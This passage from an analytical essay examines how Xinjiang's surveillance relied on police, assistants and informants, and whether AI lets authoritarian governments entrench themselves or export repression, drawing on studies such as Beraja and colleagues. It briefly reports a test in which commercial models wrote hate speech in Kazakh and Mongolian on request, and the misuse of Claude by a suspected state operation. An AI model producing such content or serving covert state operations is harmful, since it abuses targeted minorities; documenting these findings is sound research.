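Many of the new assistants were Uyghurs. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 percent of recruits were Uyghur, although Zenz and Leibold note that the sample is not representative. The work paid well for people with little schooling. Assistant police earned about 4,700 yuan a month on average in 2017, while workers in Xinjiang's smaller private businesses earned about 3,100 yuan in 2015. Some recruits also hoped a uniform would protect them from persecution, or wanted to escape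 the rules that confined Uyghurs to their home villages.

Several sources told Zenz and Leibold that superiors threatened to send minority officers to a re-education camp if they tried to resign. In February 2018 an assistant policeman from Kizilsu, in the region's west, wrote on a legal advice website that his superior had made this threat to him. The evidence is thin, and the link to his post no longer works. But if the threats were common, some of this labour was forced, and the size of the force is a poor measure of how many people were willing to serve in it.

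The Xinjiang Police Files include staffing figures for two camps that Zenz describes in Konasheher County. The larger had 331 police guarding 4,528 detainees in September 2018, about one officer to 14 detainees. The other had 54 regular officers and 280 assistants for 3,722 detainees, or one to 11. Of those assistants, 92 percent were Uyghur, while all six officers in charge were Han. In Tekes, the other county the hacked files came from, a security plan assigned guns only to officers with Han names and batons, shields or U-shaped forks to the rest.

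These ratios count everyone on the staff list, so the number of officers on duty at any one time would have been much lower. Although guards at the larger camp had locked doors and full control of people's movements, they also relied on a plainclothes police agent and on 446 detainees, about one in ten, recruited to inform on the others.

The camps also took officers away from the streets. Qira County assigned 810 assistants to its camps, 31 percent of its total. Prisons were short of staff as well. Grose quotes a 2018 post praising an officer on loan from Shanxi province who was responsible for over 2,000 state-security detainees at Khotan Prison when there was a "severe imbalance" between officers and prisoners.

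### Neighbours, visitors and informants

People who were not police did much of the surveillance. The think tank ASPI described them in a 2021 report based on leaked police records and budgets. According to Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, committees of local officials ran each neighbourhood or village together with the police and teams of outside officials, mostly Han, who visited or stayed in Uyghur homes. During the internment campaign they met at least twice a day. In the morning they assigned home visits and investigations, and in the evening they decided what to do about the results, including whether to send anyone to a camp.

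Below them were units of ten households. As the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People* explains, the leader of each unit had to organise the other nine families into security patrols, visit them to look for anything abnormal and recruit informants. Zenz and Leibold's figure of 478 per 100,000 includes none of these people.

Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old in Urumqi, went through this system in 2017 after the authorities caught him using a file-sharing app. While he was in a camp waiting for his neighbourhood committee to hold a sentence hearing, the committee's officials kept a written record of his family's daily activities. They visited the family six times in one week in February 2018.

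Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College in California, makes a similar argument about the whole country in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the backbone of Chinese surveillance, because officials and informants have to do most of the checking on where targets are. From local yearbooks, he estimates that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million general informants, most of them unpaid, which allows the secret police to stay small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the main domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents, compared with the 8.4 million China would have at the Stasi's ratio of agents to population.

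The informant total can exaggerate the extent of political surveillance. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of what general informants report concerns dissidents and other political targets, and the rest is about what is going on in society. Pei also considers the technology easy to defeat, since a mask or hat can hinder facial recognition and foil can stop police from tracking a phone. Informants are harder to avoid because people don't know which of their colleagues are informants.

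That last point applies less well to Xinjiang, where an officer at a checkpoint could make someone remove a mask or hand over a phone. Xinjiang also didn't follow the national model of watching a small share of the population. Pei estimates that China's two main blacklists cover slightly under 1 percent of the population, and he thinks another 1 percent could overwhelm the system. Authorities in Konasheher held over 12 percent of the county's minority adults in custody and were watching the rest. A government that treats nearly everyone as a suspect needs far more staff than one that follows a short list, whatever technology it has.

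### Did technology save labour or create it?

Hiring rose as the government bought more surveillance equipment. Zenz and Leibold's conclusion implies that people were making up for technology that was not yet good enough, in which case one might expect hiring to have slowed as purchases grew.

| Year | Investment in telecoms, software and IT | Security posts advertised |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.1 billion yuan | Over 10,000 |
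| 2016 | 13.6 billion yuan | 31,687 |
| 2017 | 24 billion yuan (planned) | 69,667 assistant police posts by September |

This is only rough evidence against the idea. The investment figures include ordinary telecoms and software as well as surveillance, the 2017 figure was for planned investment, and new equipment might take years to replace anyone.

There is better evidence that technology created work. According to The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, the Party commission that runs IJOP flagged 1,869,310 people in the year to June 2017 for using Zapya, a file-sharing app. That is about 17 people for every police officer in Xinjiang, based on Zenz and Leibold's estimate of the force. A computer can produce such a list easily, but someone then has to question the people on it. The adverts also support this. Xinjiang first recruited video surveillance staff in 2014 and added internet surveillance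 posts in 2015, and neither job would exist without the equipment.

But the large number of alerts probably explains what kept the new officers busy more than why Chen hired so many of them. He had introduced convenience police stations in Tibet in 2011, and its capital, Lhasa, had 161 of them within a year. He brought the same plan to Xinjiang as soon as he arrived.

Chen also hired to create jobs. Xinjiang's corporate private sector added only 38,000 jobs between 2014 and 2015, less than half the number of security posts advertised in his first year. Zenz and Leibold argue that police wages gave poor rural Uyghurs, whom the government saw as the greatest security risk, a stake in the system. If they are right, Xinjiang employed more police than the surveillance required, so the size of the force is a poor measure of how weak the technology was.

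People made up for weak technology in some tasks, such as watching screens, while technology created more work for them in others, such as following up alerts. It is hard to say how much each contributed, partly because of the sources. Studies based on job adverts and yearbooks will find a lot of people because those sources record people. Pei concedes that little is known about how the high-tech side of the surveillance works, because most accounts of it rely on records of what the government bought.

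### Since 2017

Zenz and Leibold's count of police recruitment adverts ends in 2017, and there seems to be no comparable count for later years. By 2021 the authorities had scaled back the visible signs of the police state, according to Associated Press reporting cited in The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*. Fewer checkpoints could mean that there were fewer police or that officers had moved to less visible work.

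Policing has remained intensive. In 2024 police in Korla, Xinjiang's second-largest city, detained more than 70 Uyghur officials for being "two-faced", according to Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang authorities target Uyghurs cadres in ‘dark forces’ crackdown*. The state still relied on Uyghur staff it did not trust. That winter Xinjiang became the main focus of a national security campaign, according to experts cited in Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang authorities begin winter campaign to ensure security before Chinese New Year* (2025). Kondi's purchasing records show that police have kept buying equipment, but not whether it has replaced anyone.

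Elsewhere in China, cheaper workers and volunteers have taken over some of the work. A national plan from 2023 called for a Xinjiang-style police station in every village or urban grid block by the end of 2025. But police are expensive. China Change's *China’s Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) cites an advert in Hangzhou, a wealthy eastern city, that offered auxiliaries 150,000 yuan a year including benefits. By that November some local governments were merging stations and laying off auxiliaries to save money, and Radio Free Asia reported that grid workers and volunteers were taking over their duties. Pei expects tight budgets to affect equipment before staff, because local governments pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security costs and cameras need constant cleaning and upgrades.

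## Whether AI entrenches authoritarian rule and exports spread it

Xinjiang's surveillance needed a great many people, and many of them belonged to the group under surveillance. If software could do their work, a government might keep up that kind of control for longer and with less help. This is the idea behind entrenchment, the claim that AI makes an authoritarian government harder to remove or reform. The argument has four premises:

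1. AI lets a government find its opponents more cheaply.
2. It reduces the need for police and informants, who might refuse orders.
3. These changes make revolt or reform less likely.
4. Companies can sell the tools to other governments, so the effect spreads.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI could remove this limit. The essay briefly mentions the repression of Uyghurs as a case of AI surveillance already in use, but it doesn't discuss Zenz's documents.

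### Finding opponents

Chinese police buy AI in response to unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Security agencies awarded 28,023 of those contracts to facial recognition companies. The economists compared prefectures, the level of government between province and county, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

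Something else, such as fast economic growth, might cause both protests and purchases, so the economists used the weather to predict unrest. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, thunder or rain can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it is unlikely to affect what the police buy in any other way. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the result held when they allowed for local income and government revenue.

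Officials evidently expected facial recognition to help, but it is less clear whether it led them to anyone, because contracts don't record arrests. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analyzed some 76,000 procurement notices, described China's surveillance equipment as partially coordinated at best and its effectiveness as uncertain.

That assessment came before today's language models. A face-matching system can identify only people whose pictures are on file, whereas a language model can read messages or transcribed calls and pick out people nobody was looking for. In its 2025 report *The Party's AI*, ASPI described a government-backed laboratory at Minzu University of China that develops such models for minority languages. According to Turkistan Times's summary of the findings, the goal is to help the state monitor and control communications in those languages across text,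 video and audio. In *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, Wang reported for *The New York Times* that an executive at a police technology conference in Beijing said his company was working with police in minority regions on software that could decipher more than 200 dialects and minority languages.

That was a sales pitch, and there is some evidence that the technology is less capable than advertised. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report that the models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. They conclude that AI policing is weaker than many people assume. The test is good evidence about the safeguards on commercial models, but police may use other tools, which only need to flag text, not refuse to write it. Chinese agencies may also use foreign models. According to Human Rights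 in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with its government, that misused Claude.

Even if AI makes it easier to search for people, a government still has to decide whom to search for. In Xinjiang, officials sent people to camps for being born in a certain decade or for applying for a passport, and better software would have found more such people, most of them harmless. These mistakes may not do much to weaken a government's hold on power, since it still detains its opponents along with the harmless people, as long as it can pay for the camps and doesn't create too many new enemies.

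### Replacing people who might refuse

Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, writes that surveillance tools flag people as suspicious "often without any human decision-maker involved". That may be true of the flagging, but people did most of what followed, including deciding whom to send to a camp. Xinjiang is therefore poor evidence that algorithms can already run a police state.

Xinjiang's surveillance system also relied on people for much work that could be automated. The authorities employed many Uyghurs they did not trust because they needed people who understood Uyghur conversations, and most people who do are Uyghurs. A model that could process written and spoken Uyghur would remove one of the strongest reasons for employing them.

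There is some evidence that AI reduces police hiring. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. In Xinjiang, by contrast, hiring and spending on equipment rose together. A government can use more efficient technology either to employ fewer police or to watch more people, so both findings can be true.

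A school in Xinjiang offers a small example of how machines can take over some of the work of monitoring people. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026) describes an October 2024 contract for a surveillance system at Yanqi Vocational Technical School for 796,900 yuan ($113,000). Fifteen Hikvision facial recognition devices control the cafeteria and building entrances. If a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph and the student's details. Nobody has to stand at the door or take a roll call, though somebody still has to go and find the student. The same money would have paid 14 assistant police for a year at their average 2017 wage, ignoring the system's running costs and later pay rises.

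It is less clear how much a government gains by using automation to replace people who might refuse orders. The Xinjiang Papers record that Wang Yongzhi, the Party chief of Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 people from the camps without permission. The authorities removed and prosecuted him, and the campaign continued. Tens of thousands of other officers and officials, many of them Uyghur, followed orders. Human reluctance was a weak check in Xinjiang, so automation would have removed less of a safeguard there than Amodei's argument suggests. Automation could matter more where a government relies on soldiers to fire on crowds in its own capital, since a few units refusing might decide whether the government survives.

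Staff can also leak documents, so a system with fewer employees would have fewer people who could leak them. But a more digital system holds more files for hackers to steal, as happened with the Xinjiang Police Files.

China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, may show how far the government can use AI in place of people. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also requires local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic "risks and hazards". Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. They expect AI to delete and report forbidden content, and to produce approved content and intelligence on people the state wants to watch.

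Xinjiang is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, because people supplied the labour there. But that was in one region during an emergency campaign, and the new law applies to the whole country. The claim also depends on Beijing wanting to enforce the law everywhere, when a few prosecutions under a vague law might frighten most people into obeying it. AI seems more likely to make broad enforcement practical online, where it can scan text, than to replace the officials who visit families at home.

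### Preventing revolt and reform

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They could not simply compare places with more and less of it, because police buy more where there is more unrest. Instead they looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and asked whether it had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police already had more AI. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate was roughly:

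effect of the weather on unrest = 0.918 − 0.227 × existing stock of police AI

In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.691, about a quarter smaller. Buying cameras together with AI reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by public bodies outside the security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result is less likely to reflect only well-run local governments that like new technology.

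The effect is modest and uncertain. The standard error of the 0.227 figure is 0.115, so the true value could be close to zero or about twice as large. In a quarter with average weather, extra AI made almost no difference to unrest. Although the weather was random, the police chose where to buy AI, so some other feature of those places could explain part of the result.

Local unrest can also fall without making the regime more secure. Only about a quarter of the events in the data were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, including calls for policy changes and boycotts. The economists say they do not think China's political stability is primarily due to AI "yet", and claim only that AI provides part of the state's coercive power.

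The study offers even less evidence about Xinjiang. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's security contracts for AI. It measures facial recognition, not IJOP or phone searches. Even with complete data, it would be hard to isolate the technology's effect in a county like Konasheher, where so many people were in custody that the camps would be a more obvious explanation for an end to protests than the cameras.

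The economists call their theory "AI-tocracy" because they think AI strengthens the government and the government's orders improve the AI, so each could help to sustain the other. Within two years of its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The evidence for the effect on companies seems stronger than that for the effect on unrest.

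None of this measures reform, which is a large gap in the entrenchment argument. Surveillance could make reform less likely by protecting leaders from pressure, but it could also hide problems from them. Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If people stop protesting because they fear being identified, leaders lose that information. Xinjiang's leaders collected enormous amounts of data on residents and, on Zenz's reading, became more frightened rather than better informed. AI has not obviously made a government that misjudges its population this badly safer, though such a government may still last a long time.

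### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

After a security contract that followed unrest, Chinese facial recognition companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. To find out where such technology goes, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, searched company announcements and news reports from 2008 to 2021. They found 1,636 international deals. China was the largest exporter with 250, but the United States was close behind with 215. For the 100 largest economies, they also give the average number of deals per buying country:

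| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

On these figures, the average autocracy or weak democracy made only about a quarter of its deals with China, about a tenth with the United States, and the rest with other countries. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. A ban on Chinese exports would therefore leave authoritarian buyers with plenty of other suppliers.

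China's pattern of sales is still unusual. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias. Self-restraint by American companies doesn't seem to explain the difference. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on sales to certain governments or police, and the difference existed before the first ban in 2018. But American companies may have kept quiet about some sales to autocracies, and the data would miss those.

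Buyers have their own reasons to want the technology. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more unrest, and they also bought more Chinese weapons in those years. Their purchases of American surveillance AI did not follow this pattern, and neither did mature democracies' purchases from China. Chinese aid did not predict sales, which counts against the idea that Beijing pushes the technology on countries that depend on China. Countries with no AI investment of their own also bought more from China, so some of the demand may come from a lack of alternatives at home.

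Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. The economists suggest that a government set on tightening control may buy surveillance equipment and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not claim that the technology caused the declines.

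Their most direct test of entrenchment covers only 44 countries. One of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the six transitions had been spread among the 44 countries at random, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five. The figures are consistent with entrenchment but can't establish it.

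Surveillance in Xinjiang itself also uses technology from democracies. The contract for the school in Yanqi specified Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards, which are not powerful enough to fall under US export controls on AI chips. C4ADS (2026) found government documents from 2024 and 2025 that refer to American and Taiwanese technology across data centre projects in the region.

### Exporting cameras and exporting the Xinjiang system

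In 2019, the Chinese diplomat Jiang Duan told delegates in Geneva that China's "experience in Xinjiang" could be introduced to other countries. Criner and Szadziewski's *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (2026) interprets this as an offer to export the whole approach, including the camps. Fair Observer's *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that this is already happening under the Taliban.

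Equipment sales are not enough to support such claims. A government that buys cameras does not also get the Party committees, home visits, police stations and camps that the Xinjiang system relied on. The *Guardian* reported that Chinese technology underpins Iran's control of the internet, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project listed that report in 2026 as an example of other countries adopting China's model. Iran's internet control is a serious form of repression, but a government can filter the internet without copying Xinjiang's organisation of villages into units of ten households.

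China has transferred much more of the system within its own borders than abroad. Chen Quanguo brought convenience police stations from Tibet to Xinjiang, and according to Kondi, each region deliberately adopted surveillance measures first tried in the other. In a later study of purchasing, Kondi found the same surveillance architecture in Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The Communist Party governs all four places and can send its own officials to run what it installs. It has no such power in a foreign country, and there seems to be no documented case of a foreign government reproducing Xinjiang's combination of staff, camps and Party control.

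China may go furthest beyond selling equipment in Central Asia, on Xinjiang's western border. According to C4ADS, the Party plans to use data centres in Xinjiang to extend China's data infrastructure into Central Asia. The plan is not evidence that Central Asian police already run their surveillance from Xinjiang. If it goes ahead, it may benefit Beijing more than the governments it serves. Kondi notes that Chinese law can compel state-owned companies to hand over data, so a Central Asian government that stored police records in Xinjiang might be sharing them with China.

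Language models could do some of the work that surveillance equipment still leaves to staff. Someone has to watch a camera feed or act on its alerts. A model that reads a population's messages could do part of an informant's work, though it still couldn't search a house or guard a camp. ASPI warned that countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, could import the Chinese models it studied.
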